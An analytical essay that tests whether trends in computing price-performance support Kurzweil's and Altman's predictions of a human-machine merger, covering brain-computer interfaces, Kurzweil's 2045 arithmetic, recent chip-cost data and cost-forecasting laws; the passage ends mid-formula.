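# Do trends in computing cost and capability show that humans will merge with machines?

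## What do people predict when they say humans and machines will merge?

Those who predict that humans and machines will merge expect people to join their minds, and perhaps their bodies, to computers. The best-known advocate of this merger is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and Google researcher who has published dates for it since the 1990s. His current timetable is in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

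Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, as measured by the Turing test. In this test, judges exchange text messages with a hidden machine and hidden people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper part of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain where much of human thinking takes place, to computers in the cloud. The machine part would by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045, growth in the machine part would have extended human minds "many millions-fold."

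Kurzweil uses "merge" to mean a physical connection between the brain and computers. He told Fortune in 2013 that computerized devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect it to the cloud, and that this would reach the average person in the 2030s. In a later interview quoted by PC Gamer, he described the devices as nanobots, robots the size of molecules, that would enter the brain through its capillaries. When Science Friday asked what 2045 would mean, he described an awareness that includes both the brain and the cloud. A review in Nautilus also quotes his prediction that people will rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s.

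The size of the predicted gain has varied. In an undated interview with WNYC Studios, Kurzweil spoke of a billionfold increase by 2045, though he was counting the intelligence of the whole human and machine civilization. His dates have been steadier. He has given 2029 for the Turing test since 1999 and 2045 for the merger since 2005, and he stood by his old forecast in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). He makes the forecast conditional on people meeting the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges along the way, and writes that if they fail, "our very survival is in question."

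### The basic terms

Kurzweil bases his predicted dates largely on the falling cost of computing. The usual measure is price-performance, the amount of computation per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power around 2023 as in 2005.

Multiples that large are hard to picture, so forecasters usually give a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. An 11,200-fold rise is between thirteen and fourteen doublings. Over eighteen years, that is one doubling about every sixteen months, the figure Kurzweil uses. At that pace, a quantity grows about 180-fold in ten years and nearly 33,000-fold in twenty. With a doubling time of two years, it would grow only about 1,000-fold in twenty years, so modest differences in doubling time lead to very different long-range forecasts.

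Extrapolation means forecasting by extending a past trend. For example, someone might use the sixteen-month doubling time to calculate that a dollar in 2045 will buy some 90,000 times as much computation as it did in 2023. This calculation doesn't show whether the doubling will continue, or whether anything about people follows from it.

"Singularity" is Kurzweil's name for the merger he expects around 2045. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a function is undefined, as when dividing by zero, and physicists use it for the center of a black hole. Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor for a change too large for present minds to understand, and says he does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. The economist John Quiggin traces the term to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with popularizing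 it in the 1980s and 1990s (*The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) reprints this account from Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil). Other authors use the word for runaway growth in machine intelligence, which need not involve humans, so people who agree that a singularity is coming may still disagree about whether humans will merge with machines.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Invasive BCIs need surgery. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) describes one such device, the implant made by Neuralink, Musk's BCI company. Thin threads carrying electrodes sit in the brain and record the activity of nearby neurons, and software translates the activity that goes with an intended movement into a command for a computer. Non-invasive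 BCIs need no surgery and typically work from outside the skull.

### A merge that has already begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also writes of a merge, but one that "has already started, and we are a few years in" (*The Merge*, 2017). As evidence, he says that phones control what people do and when, social media feeds control how they feel, and search engines control what they think. He expects the process to be gradual and therefore hard to notice. He writes that it could lead to people plugging electrodes into their brains, or to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot."

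Altman reports that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when humans and machines will merge seem to fall between 2025 and 2075. He gives no date himself, but writes that the merge will probably happen sooner than most people think. He also writes that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces are all going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first.

Altman treats a successful merge as one of two possible outcomes. In the other, humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system). He prefers the merge because he expects conflict between two species that both want to be dominant, and he would rather have everyone on one team. His essay describes a dependence that already exists and predicts that certain tools will arrive, but what it says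 about the closest kind of union is mostly advice rather than prediction.

Silicon Valley's critics have since adopted the loose sense of the word. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) applies it to AI's spread into every part of people's lives. Below, "loose merger" means constant dependence on phones, feeds or chatbots, with no physical link to the brain.

### Five degrees of integration

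A person can be connected to a machine in several quite different ways, from carrying a phone to having a mind in the cloud, and it helps to separate them. In a few sentences of *The Conversation*, a discussion with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, Kurzweil goes from people who feel incomplete without their phones, to Parkinson's patients who have computers in their brains, to a neocortex with a wireless link to the cloud.

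- A device in regular use. The smartphone is the obvious example. Kurzweil calls such tools "brain extenders," while granting that the vast majority have no physical connection to anyone's brain.

- A worn device. A smartwatch is a simple case. A more ambitious one is the headband under development at Conduit, a startup that trains AI models to turn brain activity, recorded without surgery, into text. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will talk with their AIs mainly by thinking.

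- A medical implant, which restores something that illness or injury took away. Researchers at the University of California, Davis gave a man with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyzes the body, an implant that let him speak with 99% accuracy over two years of independent daily use, according to Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

- An implant that enhances a healthy person, meaning one that raises abilities nobody had lost. No company sells one. Subsense, a California startup, hopes to get there by way of the nose: users would inhale tiny charged particles that travel to the brain, and magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice, and that it plans medical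 uses first and a consumer product later.

- Thinking that a brain and a machine share, or that has moved to a machine altogether. Kurzweil's cloud-connected neocortex would be shared thinking. For the complete move the classic description is in *After Life* (1989), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Both remain ideas.

These kinds of merger overlap somewhat. Subsense's particles would sit inside the head and its coils outside. A headband that carried thoughts both ways, well enough for a person to reason with the machine's help rather than just send it messages, would count as shared thinking even though it needed no surgery.

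From here on, "merger" means the widespread use of enhancing implants and shared or transferred thinking. A large share of healthy people would have to do part of their thinking through machines linked directly to the brain, or as machines. A handful of volunteers would be too few, and chatbots would not count even if a billion people used them, because they are not linked directly to the brain.

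Kurzweil's own forecast depends on this strict standard, though one could object that it is unfair because a person who works out a problem with a chatbot already does part of the thinking through a machine. At the Subsense event in September 2026, he described smartphones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and said the aim was ultimately to merge the smartphone with the brain. If owning a phone counted as merging, the merger he predicts for the 2030s would already have happened.

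The most serious objections also apply only to the most extreme forms of merging. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents Kurzweil's view alongside that of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes to a brain "the person who remains may not even be you." Kurzweil's answer, in effect, is that it is human to expand how we think, and that AI is another example. The dispute doesn't need to be settled before someone buys a phone, but people might want to settle it before replacing part of a working brain.

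Whether the prediction is true can depend entirely on how merger is defined. If it means constant reliance on devices, it had already happened when Altman wrote in 2017. If a medical implant is enough, it has happened to a small number of patients, with Neuralink counting more than thirty participants in November 2026. If merger requires enhancing healthy people, it has not happened, and Oreskovic judges Subsense's technology to be years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory. If it requires thinking shared with the cloud, even Kurzweil doesn't expect it until the 2030s, with the millions-fold gain following by 2045.

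Writers easily shift from one sense of "merge" to another. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, Vance describes the merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and presents Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as part of it. Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, has regained a great deal because the implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. But he does the thinking with his own brain, and the computer receives only a command.

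### From Moravec to the brain-interface companies

Moravec gave the idea much of its present form in his book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*. His version is more drastic than Kurzweil's. In it, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimeters of the brain, and writes a program that imitates that layer of tissue. The patient can press a button to try out the simulation in place of the original. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, and moves down to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty, and the mind runs on a computer that can speed it up, copy it or send it elsewhere.

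Moravec also tied the idea to the price of computing. He estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion instructions per second, about a million times the power of a desktop computer of the day. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold drop would take forty years, so he expected a personal computer to match a human brain around 2029. Kurzweil later predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in the same year.

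Kurzweil also wrote about merging in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which contained the 2029 prediction. The following year he gave a keynote on "The Human-Machine Merger" at Siggraph, a computer graphics conference. His *Merging Human and Machine* (2000) is a timeline adapted from the essay behind that keynote. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the date of 2045, and the 2024 book kept both dates. In Kurzweil's account of the 2030s, the biological brain gains extra layers of artificial neurons in the cloud but stays in place, whereas Moravec's surgeon removed it.

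All three men offer merger as a remedy for much the same worry. Moravec found it disappointing to think of living on while his "artificial progeny" made all the discoveries. Kurzweil says a connected neocortex would make AI an extension of people rather than their competitor, and Altman wants to avoid a contest between species.

Companies have since started developing the technology. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and its device for people with paralysis is still experimental. Altman is a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes this brain-computer interface research company as working to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026, so the two men most closely associated with the prediction now each have a role in a company trying to bring it about.

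## How does the argument get from cheap computing to merger?

Kurzweil fits the whole argument into the first paragraph of his 2024 book. Kurzweil's reasoning there has seven steps:

1. Computing power is getting cheaper.
2. Scientists understand human biology better.
3. Engineers can build at far smaller scales.
4. AI is becoming more able, and information is becoming easier to reach.
5. People are integrating these capabilities "ever more closely with our natural biological intelligence."
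6. Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, will eventually let people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.
7. In this way people will merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

Steps 1 to 4 are trends in science and engineering. Step 5 is about what people do with the results, and step 6 is a forecast about a technology nobody has built.

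Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He also argues that when one way of building computers reaches its limits, another replaces it and the exponential growth continues. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counts five ways since the 1890s: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip) is only the fifth in a series, and its end would not stop the trend.

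Good evidence supports the step from cheap computing to capable AI. Kurzweil illustrates it with neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple artificial neurons that learn from examples. In 1964 the AI pioneer Frank Rosenblatt showed him a single-layer network that could recognize printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would fix this, but he had not tried it, and networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than were then available. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computation in 2016 as in 1969, and networks of a hundred layers had become practical. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) had already described the general pattern that AI tends to improve at the pace that researchers get faster hardware.

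### The calculation behind 2045

The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 in his 2005 book.

Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does, or 10²⁶ to match ten billion brains. He expected that by the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computation. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so it would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The hardware made in a single year would therefore match the capacity of all living human brains combined.

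He thought this would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he wrote, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he judged enough for the Singularity.

### Checking the date

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ for the same $1,000 is a billionfold rise, or thirty doublings. At the sixteen-month doubling time Kurzweil gives in 2024, that would take forty years, from the early 2030s to the early 2070s. Price-performance would have to double about every five months to rise that much in the thirteen years or so between the early 2030s and 2045.

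Kurzweil used a shorter doubling time in 2005, but it doesn't close the gap. In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that information technologies were doubling in power about every year, and that this makes "a billion in thirty years." At that rate, a billionfold increase starting in the early 2030s would take until the early 2060s.

A higher starting point somewhat reduces the growth still needed. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil estimated the hardware made each year in the early 2030s at 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ calculations per second. The top of the range assumes that $1,000 buys 10²⁰ calculations per second, which he thought possible with specialized chips and the idle time of computers on the internet. That leaves a millionfold rise, or twenty doublings. To meet his timeline, computing power per dollar would still have to double every eight months. If it doubled every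 sixteen months, the rise would take until the late 2050s.

The rest of the gap closes only if the doubling time itself shrinks, and the book does assume this. Its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives the assumption from a simple model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help people design better ones. Together these give

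dW/dt = kW,

which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(ct). The equation becomes

dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W,

and its solution is proportional to exp((k/c)·e^(ct)). This is a double exponential, an exponential inside another exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

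His historical data seemed to support this. In 2001 he described plotting the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His plot curved upward. Price-performance had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 every year.

The appendix also gives a formula that matches these data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

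log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula implies a doubling time that falls from about fourteen months in 2005 to about eight months by 2045. Even so, it puts the arrival of 10²⁶ for $1,000 "around the year 2049," four years later than the main text does, and its figure for 2045 is about forty times smaller than the main text's. This discrepancy is minor on so steep a curve, and the forecast depends much more on whether the doubling time really shrinks.

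Kurzweil still expected computation per dollar to grow at an increasing rate when he spoke to the Computer History Museum in *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He said that a dollar bought a billion times more computation than when he was a student at MIT, and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years." He had enrolled in 1965, so the first billionfold increase took around forty years, with a doubling every year and a half or slightly less. A second billionfold increase in 25 years would require a doubling every ten months.

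His recent figures show no such acceleration. He told Science Friday, in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that the trend is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph," so the doubling time is constant. Under the 2005 formula, a dollar should have bought about 220,000 times as much computation in 2023 as in 2005, but by his own count it bought about 11,200 times as much. He also gave a current figure of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. If that doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the mid-2070s.

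Independent measurements of computing costs could move these dates in either direction. But with Kurzweil's own numbers, the calculation that produced 2045 now gives a different date. This result doesn't rule out merger, or even show that it will come late, because a physical link to the brain might need far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations per second.

### Why a billion?

AI Impacts raises the more basic objection that the threshold looks arbitrary. If the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when the hardware made each year is a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. Kurzweil doesn't explain why matching all human brains in the early 2030s wouldn't cause a profound disruption. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened.

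The date depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The table below assumes, as Kurzweil did, that a year's new hardware matches all human brains in the early 2030s (taken here as 2032) and that spending then stays at a trillion dollars a year.

| Yearly hardware compared with all human brains | Date if computing doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 |
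| A thousand times | 2042 | 2045 |
| A million times | 2052 | 2059 |
| A billion times | 2062 | 2072 |

The 2024 book has a smaller target, which fits the slower pace better. The machine part of a connected mind would need about ten doublings to grow from thousands of times the brain's capacity to millions. At sixteen months each, that takes a little over thirteen years, so the date of 2045 would roughly work if the first connections came in the early 2030s. But computing prices can't show that those connections will exist.

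AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts only the hardware made in one year, although he wants to compare all existing machine computation with all human brains. If production doubles every year, correcting this mistake would bring the date forward by only about a year, because all the hardware ever made would total about twice the latest year's output (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on).

Estimates of how much computation a brain performs are much less certain. Grace (2015), writing on the AI Impacts blog, collected figures from about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, based on Moravec's work, to 10²⁵, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figure for simulating the brain down to its metabolism. At 2015 prices, hardware to match one brain would have cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. With a sixteen-month doubling time, each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by about four and a half years,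 so the full range spans about half a century.

Software is a separate difficulty. Kurzweil agreed in 2005 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and pointed out that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts objects that he never used this to estimate how fast software would progress, or compared that rate with the rate for hardware, so a reader can't tell whether the software would be ready in time. It also objects that machines might have some advantages over brains, such as accuracy, without being better overall.

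AI has since advanced by a different route. The leading systems are large neural networks that learn from data and resemble the brain only loosely. Their progress supports the forecast of capable AI, but the change of route weakens the link between AI and merger. In the 2005 argument, the research that produced human-level AI would also have taught engineers how the brain works, which they would need to know to connect machines to it. Progress in AI no longer indicates that engineers are gaining that knowledge.

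### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

Moravec had asked when a machine brain would be cheap enough to be worth building. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he first estimated the computing power required. He calculated that matching the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second, ten times his estimate of a decade earlier.

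The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could already perform a few trillion instructions per second, but they cost tens of millions of dollars each. Scientists needed them for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't run, and Moravec saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. In a passage that Grace quotes, he concluded that humanlike machines would be worth building only once they were cheaper than people, with a "brain" priced at around $1,000. He expected this to happen in the 2020s.

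Grace thinks Moravec's price of $1,000 is far too low. A $1,000 brain that worked forty hours a week for a few years would cost about sixteen cents an hour, and it could earn at least several hundred times that. She estimates that a machine able to replace a worker who earns $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million if it ran for three years. That figure is right only if the machine runs day and night. Her threshold is a thousand times higher than Moravec's, so computing would become cheap enough to meet it a bit over a decade sooner.

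Her objection is convincing, and it makes Moravec's case for early human-level AI stronger. But both versions are limited as arguments for merger because they only compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a person doing the same work. A cheaper machine gives an employer a reason to buy it, but doesn't yet give the worker a reason to connect to it.

### Altman's shorter route

Altman argues that the merge will come sooner than most people think because hardware is improving exponentially and the number of smart people working on AI is growing exponentially too. He writes that "double exponential functions get away from you fast," and that he was most surprised at OpenAI by how closely AI breakthroughs tracked increases in computing power. He doesn't estimate what a brain can do or set a threshold.

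The product of two exponential trends is another exponential, not a double exponential. If hardware doubles every sixteen months and the number of researchers doubles every four years, their product keeps doubling every twelve months. For the doubling time to shorten, progress has to speed up further progress, as in Kurzweil's model. Altman describes such a loop earlier in the essay: people run AI on more computing power, and the AI works out how to build better chips.

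A larger problem is that faster AI progress could hasten either of Altman's two outcomes, the merge or the replacement of humans by digital intelligence. Exponential improvement in hardware is therefore no reason to expect the merge, which is the outcome he wants.

### From machine capacity to people

Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 also covers only machines. He multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by the dollars spent, and uses human brains only as a unit of comparison. The arithmetic would be the same if companies put all 10³⁵ calculations per second into data centers and no healthy person ever connected to them.

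In the questions and answers for his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that by the 2030s "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will predominate." This wording makes it easy to miss the gap between cheaper computing and the physical merger he predicts. If every computer counts as part of "our" intelligence, cheaper computing expands human intelligence by definition, even if nobody gets an implant.

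In the same text he treated the merger and the Singularity as separate events. He described a future with tiny robots in people's brains as "an intimate merger" and said that this was "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when machines improved their own design too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. So 2045 was originally his date for runaway machine intelligence, which he expected to come after the merger. In the 2024 book he keeps the year but uses "Singularity" for the merger itself.

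To get from machine capacity to merger, the argument needs some further assumptions about people and about the technology that would connect them. These linking premises are:

1. Brain interfaces improve at something like the pace of computers.
2. People keep getting closer to their devices, until the devices are inside them.
3. Joining with AI gives people something valuable that they can't get by using it.
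4. A large share of healthy people accept the connection.

Kurzweil has an argument for each. On interfaces, he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Expect exponential progress*, in 2008 that nanotechnology is itself an information technology, so it too follows the law of accelerating returns and doubles in capability about every year. He also had an answer for anyone who finds progress slow. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome, but with the amount of data doubling every year they were on schedule. (From 1 percent, seven doublings are enough to finish.)

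The genome is a favorable example, however, because sequencing produces data and machines can do it outside the body, while a brain interface has to work safely in living tissue. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking and says that plenty of technologies have broken his law. A reply to the review points out that the charge isn't much use without specific cases. Still, Kurzweil is the one extending the law from computers to devices in the brain, so he needs evidence that those devices follow it.

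He argues that computers are getting closer to us by comparing the machine he shared as a student, which took up half a building, with the phone that, he says, nobody now goes outside without. But all of that change happened outside the body, so the trend so far would look the same even if computers never entered it, however natural a next step that may seem.

His case for merging with computers rather than just using them rests partly on speed and capacity. He told Science Friday that phones are "a little slow" and that people would rather have thoughts appear in their brains than wait while they type. He also told Fortune in 2013 that the neocortex has about 300 million pattern recognizers, his name for its basic working units, and that a link to the cloud would remove this limit. The capacity argument is stronger, because speech or a good headset might deliver answers fast enough for most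 people, whereas thinking with a larger neocortex would require a direct link. It is also more speculative, because nobody has shown that a brain can use outside computing power as if it were its own tissue.

When people say they would never accept such a connection, Kurzweil replies that twenty years ago they didn't expect to carry phones either. He wrote in 2005 that people objected to the plow too but used it anyway. He expects them to reach the Singularity through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope." Falling prices would help, because in his account a new technology starts out expensive and unreliable and ends up working well and costing almost nothing. In 2005 he estimated that this took about ten years and predicted that it would take only two or three by the mid-2020s.

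The small steps are the most plausible part of the argument. Someone who would refuse a cloud-connected neocortex today might accept a slightly better version of an implant that friends already had. But each step would have to be worth taking for a healthy person, and cheap computing doesn't guarantee that. Kurzweil grants that people discard many technologies for every one they adopt, and that each has to be shown to meet a basic human need. Phones have met such a need, but whether a brain link would do so for healthy people is still untested.

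## Is computing still getting cheaper, and how far ahead can the trend be projected?

Computing is still getting cheaper, though probably not as fast as Kurzweil's figures imply. The longest independent record comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) estimates that the inflation-adjusted price of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014.

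The 53% figure fits Nordhaus's graph if it means that a dollar bought 53% more computing each year, so that price-performance doubled about every twenty months. If the cost had instead fallen by 53% every year for 74 years, computing would have become about 10²⁴ times cheaper, but the graph covers only sixteen powers of ten. Nordhaus thought the speed of individual chips might have grown more slowly in the last decade of the period, but that parallel processing, cloud computing and better software had made up for this in many applications.

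Kurzweil's doubling time is shorter, at sixteen months, based on the 11,200-fold rise between 2005 and 2023 that he reports in price-performance. He plots the "best achieved" price-performance, so his line follows the machines that offered the most computation per dollar at the time, even if few people bought them.

A trend line drawn through record machines can rise much faster than the value most buyers get. In the third quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 5.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold, according to sales data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Measuring progress up to then by the best chip would therefore have overstated what most buyers were getting. By the end of 2025, the TPU v6e was still the best value in the data, but it delivered only about 2.5 times the average, because the average had more than doubled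 while the record had barely moved. Epoch prices this chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would probably have paid more.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Epoch estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year, after inflation, from early 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles about every 21 months. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 27 to 16 months, so Kurzweil's figure is at the fast end of the range. But performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

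Three years is a short period, and longer ones give slower rates. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly two and a half years since the early 2010s. An older Epoch AI study of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPU models that AI researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the most powerful ones.

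| What the series follows | Doubling time | Rise over twenty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best machines, 2005–2023 (Kurzweil) | 16 months | 33,000-fold |
| A standard computation, 1940–2014 (Nordhaus) | 20 months | 4,900-fold |
| Average dollar spent on AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 21 months | 2,900-fold |
| GPUs typical of AI research (Epoch AI) | 25 months | 810-fold |
| AI chips across generations since the early 2010s (Epoch AI) | 30 months | 260-fold |
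| Most powerful GPUs (Epoch AI) | 35 months | 110-fold |

The choice of chips explains part of this spread. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100, released in 2016. A comparison of these two chips alone would suggest that computation per dollar doubles every eighteen months.

AI developers have sped up computing by using less precise numbers, but this source of gains has nearly run out. A chip handles roughly twice as many operations when each number is half as long. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch sees little or no room to go further. Epoch's 49% figure largely excludes this effect because Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on.

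The price of AI output has fallen much faster than the price of computing. Epoch AI measured the price of reaching a fixed test score and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell fortyfold a year. Across six tests, the price fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, though the steepest drops were recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a larger set of prices, estimates that the price fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models.

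Chips that improve by 50% a year can explain only a small part of that decline. The rest, a factor of roughly three to seven a year, has to come from better algorithms, competition and other economic forces. Prices that aren't adjusted for quality have also dropped. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of a token, the small chunk of text that AI companies use as a billing unit, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier.

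These falls matter to anyone who wants to use AI or connect a brain to it. But they don't bring Kurzweil's projected date of 2045 any closer, because his calculation counts raw operations per second, not how well software uses them.

### Cheaper computing and greater spending

The world's supply of AI computing is growing much faster than price-performance. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

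Most of this growth comes from higher spending rather than cheaper computing. In Epoch's sales data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold increase in constant dollars. Each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of that period as at the beginning. Together, these changes increased the computing power sold per quarter about fortyfold.

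The trend is similar for supercomputers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware costs doubled every year. At those rates, performance per dollar doubled only about every three years.

Spending can't keep growing like this for long. AI chip purchases were running at $240 billion a year in late 2025. Another sixteenfold increase would bring them to nearly $4 trillion a year, and one more to over $60 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Kurzweil's calculation requires less growth. It assumes spending of a trillion dollars a year from the early 2030s, and spending on AI chips alone had reached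 about a quarter of that by the end of 2025.

Heavy demand has also pushed some prices up. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, even as the cost of each computation fell. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip, was the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. The firms that make it also supply memory for smartphones, cars and game consoles, and demand for AI chips raised prices in all these industries in 2025. Spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The increase reflects larger volumes as well as any rise in prices.

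Supply was still short in November 2026. Epoch AI judged in a 2026 analysis that a "compute crunch" was probably near, which would raise the price of access to the best models while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. It is harder to tell whether the shortage made computation itself more expensive in 2026, because Epoch's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025. Sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete.

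Theoretical performance per dollar also doesn't fully capture what the newest chips can do. Epoch's figures use each chip's theoretical peak speed, but AI agents also depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year with these factors included, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone.

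### Extending the line

Forecasters mostly use one of two rules to project costs. Moore's law, in its general form, assumes that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law assumes that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows in proportion to e^(gt), and cost is proportional to x^(−b), then cost is proportional to e^(−bgt), which is the exponential decline over time that Moore's law describes.

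Nagy and colleagues tested both rules on historical data in 2013 and reported that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

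If sales level off after a spending boom, Moore's law predicts that the price of computing will keep falling at the same pace, while Wright's law predicts that it will fall more slowly, because each doubling of cumulative production will take longer. If Wright's law is the better guide, some of today's progress in price-performance depends on growth in purchases that can't continue.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how far off such forecasts tend to be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a shock that raises cost one year also raises the expected cost in every later year, and forecast errors accumulate.

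Their formula for the expected squared error is

E[(ℰ/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

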